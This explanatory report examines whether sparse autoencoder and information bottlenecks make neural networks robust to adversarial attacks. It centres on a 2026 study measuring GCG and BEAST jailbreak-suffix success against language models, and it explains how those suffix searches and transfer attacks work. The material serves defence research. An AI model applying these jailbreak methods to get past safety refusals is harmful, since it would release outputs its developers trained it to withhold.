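# The representational bottleneck hypothesis for adversarial robustness in neural networks

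## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it uses

The representational bottleneck hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why some neural networks resist attack better than others. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. According to the hypothesis, forcing these activations through a restricted code gives an attacker fewer ways to manipulate them, so attacks succeed less often.

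The name comes from Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026). They inserted a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features, into a single layer of each of the openly available language models they tested, then attacked the models with and without it. In most comparisons, the attacks succeeded less often with the autoencoder in place. In the abstract, they cautiously call the findings "consistent with" the idea that sparse projection "reshapes the optimization geometry" that attacks exploit. In the Discussion, they write that sparse projection "constrains the geometry available to adversarial optimization". This is a stronger claim because a constrained geometry leaves any attacker fewer options, while a reshaped one might be hard for one search method and easy for another.

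The hypothesis does not specify whether a bottleneck shrinks the set of inputs that cause the model to make errors or only makes those inputs harder to find. A smaller set would protect against every attacker, including those who use methods not yet invented, whereas protection that comes only from a harder search would last until someone develops a better search method. Most of the evidence on the hypothesis comes from experiments that run an attack and count its successes, which measures both effects together.

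### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The standard definition comes from work on image classifiers. For an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call x′ an adversarial example if it lies close to x and the classifier gets it wrong. With a fixed limit ε on the distance, that is

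‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The first condition confines the attacker to a "norm ball" of radius ε around the original. A norm measures the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 as a typical limit, which lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A viewer will hardly notice such a change. The ball is a proxy for "still looks the same". Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the new label would be correct.

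Once the ball is fixed, a classifier is robust at an image if the ball around that image contains no misclassified point. Researchers can usually measure only robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried. This figure may overstate the classifier's robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it but not raise it.

For language models the forbidden output is an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse, and a prompt that draws the answer out anyway is a "jailbreak". The attacks in the 2026 study leave the harmful request as it is and append a suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned the search for such a suffix into an optimization problem. A harmful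 answer can take many forms, so they did not try to specify one. They scored a suffix by how likely it made the model to begin its reply by agreeing to the request:

L(suffix) = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix).

A low value means that agreement is likely, and a model that has begun to agree tends to carry on.

Attacks on language models have no equivalent of the norm ball. Rando and colleagues observe that a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the input. The practical limit is the length of the suffix, often 20 tokens, which still allows 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Success is also less clearly defined, because the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that produce an output judged harmful, and the judge is commonly another language model that makes errors too.

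Among 10¹⁰⁰ candidate suffixes, it would be surprising if none worked, with or without a bottleneck. For language models, then, "harder to fool" can plausibly mean at most that working suffixes become rarer, not that adversarial examples disappear.

### Two loss landscapes

In machine learning, "loss landscape" usually means the error of a network as a function of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training walks downhill on it. The attacker's loss landscape is a different function. The weights stay fixed and the attacker's objective varies with the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote both into one formula for image classifiers:

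min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to the image and S for the set of changes allowed. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the problem of training a robust network. (Image attackers push the loss on the correct label up, while suffix attackers push the loss on a wanted reply down. Only the sign differs.)

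The hypothesis concerns the inner problem. Training landscapes play no part in the 2026 study's result, because Saiyed and colleagues inserted autoencoders that others had already trained and did not change the language models' weights. Throughout this report, "the plain model" means the network without the bottleneck, and "the defended model" means the same network with it.

Mądry and colleagues also ran gradient searches against ordinary classifiers, starting from 100,000 random points in the ball of allowed perturbations around each of several images. The searches ended at many local maxima of the loss, which were far apart but nearly all of similar height. The starting point therefore hardly matters, so a failed gradient attack is evidence that other gradient attacks wouldn't do much better. If a bottleneck made the maxima vary more in height, a failed attack on the defended model would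 be weaker evidence than a failed attack on an ordinary one.

### How the attacks search

The search that Mądry and colleagues ran is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image (the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest), takes a step of size α, and clips the result back into the ball if it has left. It then repeats:

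xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))).

Text does not allow this, since there is no token halfway between two others. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist, at each step, replacement tokens that should lower the loss. It then runs the model on a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist to measure the true loss of each, and keeps the best. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put the standard budget at 500 steps of 512 trials for a 20-token suffix, or 256,000 trials in all. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), who adapt GCG to interpretability research in *ADAPT*, point out that the method assumes the gradient at a token predicts the effect of replacing the whole token. This assumption is GCG's weak point, because a gradient describes only small changes and replacing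 a token is a large one.

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced BEAST in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*. It uses no gradients and builds the suffix from left to right by beam search. At each step it takes a fixed number of partial suffixes, tries several next tokens for each, sampled from the model's own predictions, and keeps the highest-scoring results. Saiyed and colleagues kept 15 partial suffixes and tried 15 extensions of each, which makes 225 candidates a step and a little over 4,000 for a 20-token suffix, about a sixtieth of GCG's standard budget. BEAST is a useful check because a defence cannot stop it by spoiling gradients, but its search is small, so withstanding it is only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

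Attacks also differ in the access they require. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights and can compute any gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. GCG needs white-box access. Saiyed and colleagues also list BEAST as white-box, though it needs only the probabilities, which Nasr and colleagues would count as a form of black-box access.

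In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimizes the attack against the defended model itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes the attack on one model and tries it on another, for instance by finding a suffix on the undefended model and giving it to the defended one. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, so withstanding only them is weaker evidence of robustness. For example, the robust classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest direct attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

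Running GCG through the autoencoder, as the 2026 study does, is adaptive in this sense because GCG follows the defended model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues have a stricter standard, under which an unmodified generic algorithm such as GCG does not count as an adaptive evaluation. They say the attacker should redesign the method for the particular defence and devote substantial resources to running it.

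### What a sparse autoencoder does to an activation

Current language models are transformers, networks that process a text as a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. For each token the model carries along a vector h, the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In the notation of Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly simplified, a layer does two things in turn:

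h ← h + Attn(h)
h ← h + MLP(h)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP step, a small network, processes the token's own vector. Later layers receive the work of earlier ones only through the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls this stream the bottleneck between layers and suggests that this is why small errors in reconstructing it can noticeably damage the model's predictions. Replacing h at one layer changes the input to every later step.

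A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces such a replacement in two steps, encoding and decoding:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training rewards a ĥ close to h and penalizes activity in z. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Saiyed and colleagues tried SAEs with L0 from 11 to 310 on Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google.

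Their defended model runs the plain model up to the chosen layer, replaces h with ĥ and continues. This discards the reconstruction error, which is the difference between h and ĥ. That loss makes the SAE a bottleneck, and some other defences built on SAEs do not have it. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) shift selected features to make jailbreaks fail, but then add the reconstruction error back. If the shift is zero, their model is the same as the plain model. They show that, for fixed settings, the intervention amounts to adding one constant vector to h. Their defence may work well, but because it restores the reconstruction error, its success is not evidence about bottlenecks.

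Saiyed and colleagues write the encoder with a ReLU, but the Gemma SAEs they used, which Lieberum and colleagues trained, have a JumpReLU. A JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A feature's activation therefore jumps from zero to above the threshold, and the gradient just below the threshold is zero, so it doesn't show that the jump is near.

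### Three kinds of bottleneck

The bottleneck in an SAE is a limit on how many features can be active at once. The SAE's code is wider than the activation it replaces. In Gemma-2 9B, the residual stream has 3,584 dimensions and the SAE has about 16,000 features. Across the six models in the main experiments of the 2026 study, the code is roughly 4.6 to 28 times as wide as the activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the extra width as essential because, if a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), the code needs a separate place for each feature.

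A sparse bottleneck is a code with many possible features, only a few of which may be active at once. One of the SAEs that Mendoza-Smith trained turns an activation of 512 numbers into 4,096 features and keeps the 64 strongest. Each token's reconstruction therefore lies in a slice of the activation space that has at most 64 dimensions. But different tokens may use different features, and together their slices can span the whole space. An attacker who can change which features are active can move the reconstruction from one slice to another.

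A narrow bottleneck has few dimensions, all of which may be active. Suppose a linear code compresses 512 numbers into 32. For every input, the reconstruction lies in the same 32-dimensional subspace. An attacker can no longer change the reconstruction along the other 480 directions, but can change it within the subspace as easily as before. Whether this improves robustness depends on which directions the attack needs.

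An information bottleneck need not limit either the width or the number of active entries. It is a training penalty on how much the code Z retains about the input X, which changes the training objective to

task loss + β · I(X; Z),

where I measures the retained information in bits and β sets the price of each bit. Adding noise to the code is a common way to keep that quantity low. Suppose the code has 512 independent numbers, each a bell-curve signal plus bell-curve noise. If the signal has three times the variance of the noise, each number carries ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit, and the code carries 512. If signal and noise have equal variance, each number carries half a bit and the code 256. The code is as wide as ever and every entry is active, but the noise now drowns small differences between inputs, and an attacker's small change may be one of them.

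These restrictions do not imply one another. In the sparse example, the choice of which 64 of the 4,096 features are active can carry up to about 470 bits. The strengths of the active features can carry additional bits, and once these are counted, the sparse code limits information no more tightly than the noisy code with 512 bits. A result about one kind of bottleneck therefore needs further argument before it supports a claim about another.

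### Gradient masking and the rival views

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A toy SAE shows how sparsity could cause it. Suppose the SAE has four features, which point right, left, up and down, and keeps only the strongest. Given the activation (1.0, 0.1), it outputs the reconstruction (1.0, 0). If the second number rises to 0.3, the reconstruction stays the same, so the bottleneck has removed the change. If it rises to 1.1, the "up" feature becomes the strongest and the reconstruction jumps to (0, 1.1), which gives every later layer a very different input. Until that switch, the gradient with respect to the second number is zero, so a gradient attack would get no signal that increasing it could help. Real SAEs keep dozens of features, which makes the effect less sharp, but it remains possible in principle.

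Saiyed and colleagues deny that gradient masking explains their results, arguing that their attacks had full access to gradients through the SAE. Such access does not by itself rule out masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that a defence built from differentiable operations can still have misleading gradients, because following them need not lead to the highest loss overall. They also list signs of masking, such as black-box attacks beating white-box ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes defences that mask gradients as exploiting weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

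Researchers disagree about what bottlenecks do. The hypothesis itself is that bottlenecks protect, because the restricted code removes routes that attacks depend on and so leaves fewer harmful inputs. A second view is that bottlenecks hide harmful inputs, so that attacks succeed less often only because they search less well, and a better attack should succeed more often. A third view is that compression harms, because squeezing a network's features together, or concentrating its computation in a few directions, gives attackers an advantage they lack against the plain network. If so, a bottleneck could make the network less robust.

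## The case from language models for a sparse bottleneck

The claim that sparse bottlenecks protect language models rests on a short linear algebra argument and on experiments that Saiyed and colleagues ran on six language models. The argument shows that an SAE blocks nearly all small changes to an activation.

### Why a sparse code could constrain an attacker

The defended model replaces the activation h with the reconstruction ĥ, so a suffix can influence the answer only by changing ĥ. How freely an attacker can change ĥ depends on how much of a change in h passes through the SAE.

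For any given activation, some features are active and the others are zero. Let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active feature and a 0 for every inactive one. The encoding and decoding steps then combine into

ĥ = D M (E h + b) + c.

If a change to h is small enough to leave the same features active, M stays constant, and the derivative of ĥ with respect to h is the matrix

J = D M E.

This matrix is the SAE's local Jacobian. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which the output can move, cannot exceed the number of ones in M. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders all have this structure (a TopK encoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features). Each SAE is piecewise affine, with one affine map for each possible set of active features, and the size of the set gives the rank of the map.

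Suppose only one feature is active, with encoder row e and decoder column d. A small change δ in the activation h then changes the reconstruction by (e · δ) d. The attacker can move the reconstruction only along d, and any δ perpendicular to e has no effect. With 68 active features, the attacker can move it along at most 68 independent directions. Activations in Gemma-2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so an SAE with an L0 of 11 passes at most 0.3% of the directions at a typical token. The figure is 1.9% for an L0 of 68 and 8.6% for an L0 of 310. At an L0 of 68, there are at least 3,516 independent directions in which an attacker could nudge h directly without affecting the answer.

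The same limit applies to gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to h is Jᵀ times its gradient with respect to ĥ, so it is a linear combination of the encoder rows of the active features. At an L0 of 11, it combines about 11 vectors per token, whatever the attacker's goal. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same fact to save computation. Inactive features contribute nothing to the step between two TopK codes, so the method needs only a small matrix with one row and one column for each active feature.

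Every direction counts equally in these percentages, but the few that pass matter a great deal. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for Gemma-2 2B when a reconstruction replaces the residual stream at layer 12, the layer that Saiyed and colleagues chose for the same model. A JumpReLU SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 19 passes about 0.8% of the 2,304 directions, yet it recovers 93.9% of the model's predictive performance on ordinary text, where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros. The remaining 6% is a noticeable loss, since the model gives the correct next token roughly a third less probability on average.

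The hypothesis works only if attacks depend on something that ordinary text does not need, and there is some evidence that they do. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public dataset through Llama 3.1 8B and compared the SAE features active at the last token of each prompt. Successful jailbreaks activated more features than failed ones. Among the 100 features most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. Selecting features by their correlation with success guarantees some gap, so the higher overall count is better evidence. If successful attacks need an unusually large number of features, a code that allows only a few should hinder them.

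But most of these SAEs do not limit how many features can be active on a single input; only a TopK SAE does. L0 is an average, and with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder a strange input can activate many more features than a normal one. Suresh and colleagues chose an SAE without a fixed limit so that they could observe this. They used Goodfire's layer-19 SAE with about 65,000 features, which matches the one that Saiyed and colleagues inserted into the same language model. The 1.9% bound for Gemma may also fail on some inputs, because the L0 of 68 listed on Neuronpedia's catalogue page for that SAE, *20-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, is an average.

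The active set also changes with the input. There are about 10¹⁹⁰ ways to choose 68 features out of 16,384, so the attacker faces a very large number of small subspaces. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, 2026) found that, in most of the scenarios tested, tiny changes to a text can alter which concepts an SAE appears to detect while hardly changing the language model's own activations. An attacker can therefore influence M as well as h, and the Jacobian does not capture changes in M.

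Replacing a token in a suffix normally switches many features on and off at once. The rank argument therefore strictly limits what an attacker can learn from the gradient at one point, but it limits much more loosely which reconstructions the attacker can reach by trying whole tokens. It is a good reason to expect gradient-guided attacks to struggle. Whether it is also a reason to expect fewer working suffixes depends on how much the many small subspaces cover together.

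### The design of the 2026 study

GCG is a natural test of the argument because it shortlists replacement tokens using the gradient that the SAE restricts. Saiyed and colleagues inserted each SAE into the model's forward pass, so the gradient flows back through the decoder and the encoder to the tokens. They did not train the language models or the SAEs.

The main experiments used six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters: three from Google's Gemma-2 family, two from Meta's LLaMA family and one from Mistral. Each model had one SAE, usually near the middle of the network. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on language models. For each request, HarmBench also supplies the agreeing opening that the attack tries to make the model produce. Most conditions used about 218 requests. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request and produced a 20-token suffix.

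For every request, they searched for one suffix on the plain model and another on the defended model, then tried both suffixes and the bare request on both versions. This measures adaptive and transfer attacks separately. It also required a lot of computation, since two GCG searches per request on six models come to roughly 2,600 searches, before counting BEAST.

### Attacks optimized on the model they target

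The main comparison tests each version of the model against suffixes optimized on that same version. Across the six models, GCG's median success rate was 55.0% on the plain models and 19.05% on the defended ones. BEAST's median fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. The medians calculated from the per-model results in the appendix are the same for BEAST but are 53.2% and 20.0% for GCG, a difference too small to affect the conclusion. The SAE cut GCG's median success rate by a factor of nearly three and BEAST's by a factor of two, but the effect varied widely between models.

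The drop in BEAST's success rate is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than its size suggests, because BEAST doesn't use gradients and so gradient masking cannot explain the drop. But BEAST was already a weak attack, succeeding on only about a fifth of requests against models without the SAE.

The two LLaMA models provide a second piece of support. Their SAEs, both from Goodfire, use an ordinary ReLU, so their reconstructions change continuously, without the hidden jumps of a JumpReLU. GCG still succeeded less often on both defended models, so the jumps can't fully explain the drop. However, with a ReLU, as with a JumpReLU, an inactive feature contributes no gradient, even when it is close to becoming active.

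### Suffixes carried over from the plain model

In practice, attackers may more often be unaware of the SAE or unable to run it. The protection looked stronger against such attackers. The table gives the success rates of GCG suffixes that Saiyed and colleagues found on each plain model and then tried on both versions.

| Model | Layer of the SAE | SAE features | Success on the plain model | Success on the defended model |
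|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 12 | 16,000 | 53.2% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 19 | 16,000 | 77.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 34 | 131,000 | 74.8% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 19 | 65,000 | 49.5% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 50 | 65,000 | 43.1% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 65,000 | 53.2% | 9.6% |

Every model shows a large drop, and with standard errors of two to four percentage points, none of the drops is plausibly noise. The reduction ranges from about half on Gemma-2 27B to almost nine-tenths on Gemma-2 9B. Model size does not obviously explain the difference, since the reduction on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model lies in between. The SAEs differ in width, origin, training and underlying model, and six cases are too few to tell which of these matters.

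Saiyed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer between models. This matters because an attacker often cannot see inside a commercial model and has to prepare the suffix on an open one. GCG suffixes succeeded 8.75% of the time when neither model was defended and 2.65% of the time when both were. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the SAE disrupts whatever adversarial suffixes have in common across models.

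Transfer declines partly because suffixes found on defended models are less effective even against those models, where GCG's median success was only 19.05%. Dividing transfer success by success on the original target gives about 16% for plain models (8.75 out of 55.0) and 14% for defended models (2.65 out of 19.05). The calculation is rough, because a suffix may succeed on the second model for a request where it failed on the first. But it suggests that the SAE reduces transfer between models mainly because GCG finds fewer good suffixes.

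### Varying the sparsity

If robustness depends on the number of open directions, a sparser code should protect better. Lieberum and colleagues released several Gemma SAEs for each layer, at different levels of sparsity, which makes this easy to test. Saiyed and colleagues tried five of them at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B.

| L0 | Directions passed, at most | Plain-model suffixes on the defended model | Defended-model suffixes on the plain model |
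|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 26.0% |
| 36 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| 68 | 1.9% | 14.4% | 28.8% |
| 138 | 3.9% | 15.6% | 35.8% |
| 310 | 8.6% | 21.2% | 43.8% |

Plain-model suffixes succeed more often with each increase in L0, a pattern Saiyed and colleagues call a "dose–response relationship". Most of the rise comes between an L0 of 36 and 68, while doubling the L0 from 68 to 138 changes the rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Even with the least sparse SAE, which passes 28 times as many directions as the sparsest, the attack's success rate stays far below the 77.3% it reaches on the plain model.

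The LLaMA-3.1 8B experiments used TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features. Suffixes from the plain model worked on the defended model 0.5% of the time with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% of the time with 128 or 256. This trend agrees with the Gemma result, but with about 218 requests, these rates correspond to one success and five successes. If sparsity made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about one time in five. In the reverse direction, where success is more common, suffixes from the defended model worked on the plain model 35.0% of the time with 32 features and 48.2% with 256, rising at each step.

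The study's results suggest that factors other than sparsity also matter. In the main experiments, at layer 19 of LLaMA-3.1 8B, the Goodfire SAE let through 22.5% of the plain-model suffixes, while the TopK SAEs let through between 0.5% and 2.3%. Switching SAE families thus made about ten times as much difference as an eightfold change in sparsity among the TopK SAEs. The families differ in the encoder, the number of features and the limit on active features, and any of these could be responsible.

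The Gemma trend is also hard to attribute to rank, because a sparser SAE both passes fewer directions and reconstructs the activation less accurately. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports that Gemma-2 2B's prediction loss rises by 0.450 at an L0 of 19, some fifty times the increase of 0.008 at an L0 near 640. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, similarly warn that if a researcher edits an SAE feature and feeds the model the bare reconstruction, the result combines the effect of the edit with the effect of losing the reconstruction error. Saiyed and colleagues edit no features, so their only intervention is removing that error. The error may contain components that attacks need, and it certainly contains information that the model uses for ordinary text.

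Holding L0 fixed while varying the number of features could separate the two effects. At an L0 of 19, the increase in loss for Gemma-2 2B falls from 0.579 with about 4,000 features to 0.378 with about 65,000, while the limit on directions stays the same. The wider SAEs should protect as well as the narrower ones if the protection depends on rank, but less well if it depends on disturbance. The public code of Saiyed and colleagues includes settings for a similar sweep on Gemma-2 9B, with 16,000, 65,000 and 131,000 features.

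### Varying the depth

Saiyed and colleagues then kept the sparsity fixed and moved the SAE to different layers. On Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, plain-model suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 3.7% at layer 10, 13.9% at layer 20 and 8.1% at layer 30. The rate rose to 51.4% at layer 35. They ran the same test on LLaMA-3.1 8B and on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which they added to check whether the pattern held in another model family.

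| Layer of the SAE | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 49.5% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 31.6% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| 19 | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| 23 | 7.3% | 59.6% |
| 27 | 6.0% | 53.7% |

In all three models, an SAE gives less protection in the last part of the network, though how much less varies greatly. At layer 23, an SAE gave no protection on Qwen but still stopped most of the suffixes on LLaMA. The earliest layer is not always the best either, since an SAE at layer 3 of Qwen stopped fewer than half of the suffixes that had worked on the plain model.

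The rank argument does not predict any of this, because at a fixed L0 the limit on open directions is the same at layer 5 as at layer 35. Saiyed and colleagues propose that an early SAE intervenes "before adversarial features are fully formed", and that the adversarial signal becomes more stable in later layers. This makes sense if the middle layers determine whether the model complies or refuses. A late SAE would then receive that outcome already encoded in strong features, which even a sparse code preserves. The results could also arise for a reason less favourable to the defence, because an error introduced early passes through more layers and has more opportunity to change the model's behaviour. Saiyed and colleagues found that very early SAEs changed how Gemma responded to requests with no suffix, and they recommend intermediate layers for that reason.

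Apart from the reverse transfers, both ablations measure suffixes that GCG found on the plain model, without any knowledge of the SAE. The results show whether a bottleneck destroys what an existing attack relied on. They don't show how well an adaptive attacker would do, at an L0 of 11 or at layer 7, by searching for a new attack that relies on whatever the bottleneck lets through. The transfer rate of 8.75% between plain models also shows that most suffixes fail when the network changes, and inserting an SAE is one such change. The sparsity and depth trends are therefore good evidence about how strongly different SAEs disrupt finished suffixes, but only indirect evidence about how tightly they constrain a new search.

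### How Saiyed and colleagues explain the results

Saiyed and colleagues also analyzed the attacks as they ran. They found that successful suffixes tend to activate overlapping sets of SAE features, and that on the defended model GCG's gradients become more repetitive and its loss stays higher. Combining this with the results above, they infer that attacks depend on a shared set of sparse features, and that the SAE disrupts this set, which leaves fewer useful directions for the attacker to search. This would explain the trends in both sparsity and depth, because a sparser code would limit the search further, and an SAE placed earlier would remove the adversarial features before later layers could build on them.

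They do not claim that the SAE is the most effective defence available. They cite Smoothed Embeddings, a defence that adds random noise to the model's representation of the input and reduced GCG's success rate on the Vicuna model from 94% to 0%. They say such work does not explain how the defence changes the attacker's optimization, and they want the bottleneck hypothesis to provide that explanation.

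Saiyed and colleagues reject gradient masking as an explanation chiefly because the attacker had full access to gradients. They also report that tripling the number of GCG steps did not help suffixes optimized on the plain model get past the SAE, which they take as evidence that the bottleneck "is not easily bypassed by longer optimization alone".

Two of the results above strengthen their position. BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, also did worse against the defended model. And suffixes that GCG had found on the plain model, with undisturbed gradients, failed on the defended one, so masking cannot explain those failures. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore point to three kinds of attack (gradient-based, sampling-based and transferred) that usually did worse against the SAE. For prompts written in advance, with no optimization against either model, the improvement was smaller and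 depended on which judge decided whether an answer was harmful.

### Related evidence and the lack of a replication

As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the study and no published reply to it. The conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the paper in 2026, and the paper's code is public. The LLaMA-3.1 8B experiments need about 20 GB of graphics memory, according to estimates in the code's documentation. A single high-end consumer card can provide that, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to replicating the results on the smaller models.

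Other groups have published related results but didn't test the same thing. Suresh and colleagues later fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its SAE features on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 0.09%. This supports the idea that the extra features help jailbreaks to work. But the fine-tuned model contains no SAE or bottleneck, and the test prompts came from a fixed dataset, not from an attacker trying to get around the change.

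Assogba and colleagues tested their steering defence on four models and thirteen jailbreak attacks. Its trade-off between safety and usefulness matched or beat that of defences that work on the raw activations. That makes SAE features a convenient place to intervene, but the method does not impose a bottleneck.

The most suggestive related finding comes from *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which compares an ordinary model with one hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). With the same number of features and the same sparsity, an SAE reconstructed the hardened model's activations more accurately. The mean squared error was 1.1293 for the hardened model and 1.1601 for the ordinary one, a reduction of 2.65%, and the ranges across three training runs of the SAE did not overlap. If robust models tend to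 have activations that suit a sparse code, sparsity and robustness may be connected independently of GCG and of any quirk of inserting an SAE. But the difference is small, and it concerns how robustness affects a representation, whereas the hypothesis is that a sparser representation makes a model more robust.

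## The case from image models for sparse codes and limited information

Researchers were training image classifiers with bottlenecks almost ten years before Saiyed and colleagues named the hypothesis. This earlier work adds to the case from language models because a classifier can have its bottleneck from the start of training and learn to work within it, whereas Saiyed and colleagues inserted theirs into finished models. For very simple classifiers, researchers can also prove that no attack within a given norm ball will succeed.

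The pre-2025 results in this section show where the idea came from and what its supporters expected of it, but they are poor evidence of how a bottleneck would fare against a current attack. The networks were small by current standards, attacks have since improved, and other researchers later retested the best-known claims.

### Limiting what the code holds about the image

The oldest version of the idea limits information. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general principle for compressing data. Let X be an image, Y its label and Z the code that a network computes from the image. The principle is to choose the code that maximizes

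I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X),

where I(Z; Y) is the information the code holds about the label, I(Z; X) is the information it holds about the image, and β sets the price of each bit of the latter. A good code keeps what helps to predict the label and drops the rest.

Nobody can compute these two quantities exactly for a deep network and real photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each with a bound that a network can be trained on. Their method, VIB, minimizes the average over the training images of

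E[−log q(y|z)] + β · KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The encoder p(z|x) turns an image x into a bell-shaped distribution over codes, with a mean and spread that the network computes, and z is a code drawn from that distribution. E is the average over these draws. The classifier q(y|z) gives the probability of the correct label y. The reference r(z) is a standard bell curve, the same for every image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

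The first term is the usual classification loss. The second limits information by penalizing the difference between each image's code distribution and the reference. The penalty is zero when the two match, but the code then reveals nothing about the image. To make images distinguishable, the network has to move their codes away from the reference, which increases the penalty.

Alemi and colleagues expected this to help against attacks because each image occupies a region of the code space rather than a single point. A change to the image has to be larger to stand out from the noise.

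The VIB experiments, now mainly of historical interest, began with MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images. Every network classified more than 98.4% of the unaltered test images correctly. A strong optimization attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, while VIB networks remained much more accurate over a fairly wide range of β. Classification was best when the code held roughly 10 to 100 bits. Accuracy collapsed when the code held less than about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), which is too little to represent ten classes.

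They then put a VIB code on top of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With about 45 bits per image, it classified 80.12% of the images correctly, slightly below the original network's 80.4%. The attack altered 30 correctly classified photographs to make the networks label them "soccer ball". It succeeded on all 30 against the two networks without VIB, and on 17 against the VIB network. The changes to the images were also about three times as large for the VIB network as for the original network, measured by the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean distance).

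This result is weaker than 13 failures out of 30 suggests, because those 13 images were still misclassified. By the definition of an adversarial example used for image classifiers, the attack succeeded on all 30. VIB helped by making the attacker change the images more, often visibly.

When Alemi and colleagues switched off the noise during the attack and used only the mean code, the results barely changed, so the protection came from what the network had learned in training. But compression probably does not explain all of that protection. On MNIST, the VIB networks resisted attacks surprisingly well even when β was close to zero, which leaves almost no penalty on information. Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the form of the encoder and classifier, which together behave approximately like a quadratic function, which can be more robust than a linear one.

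### Why less information might mean less to exploit

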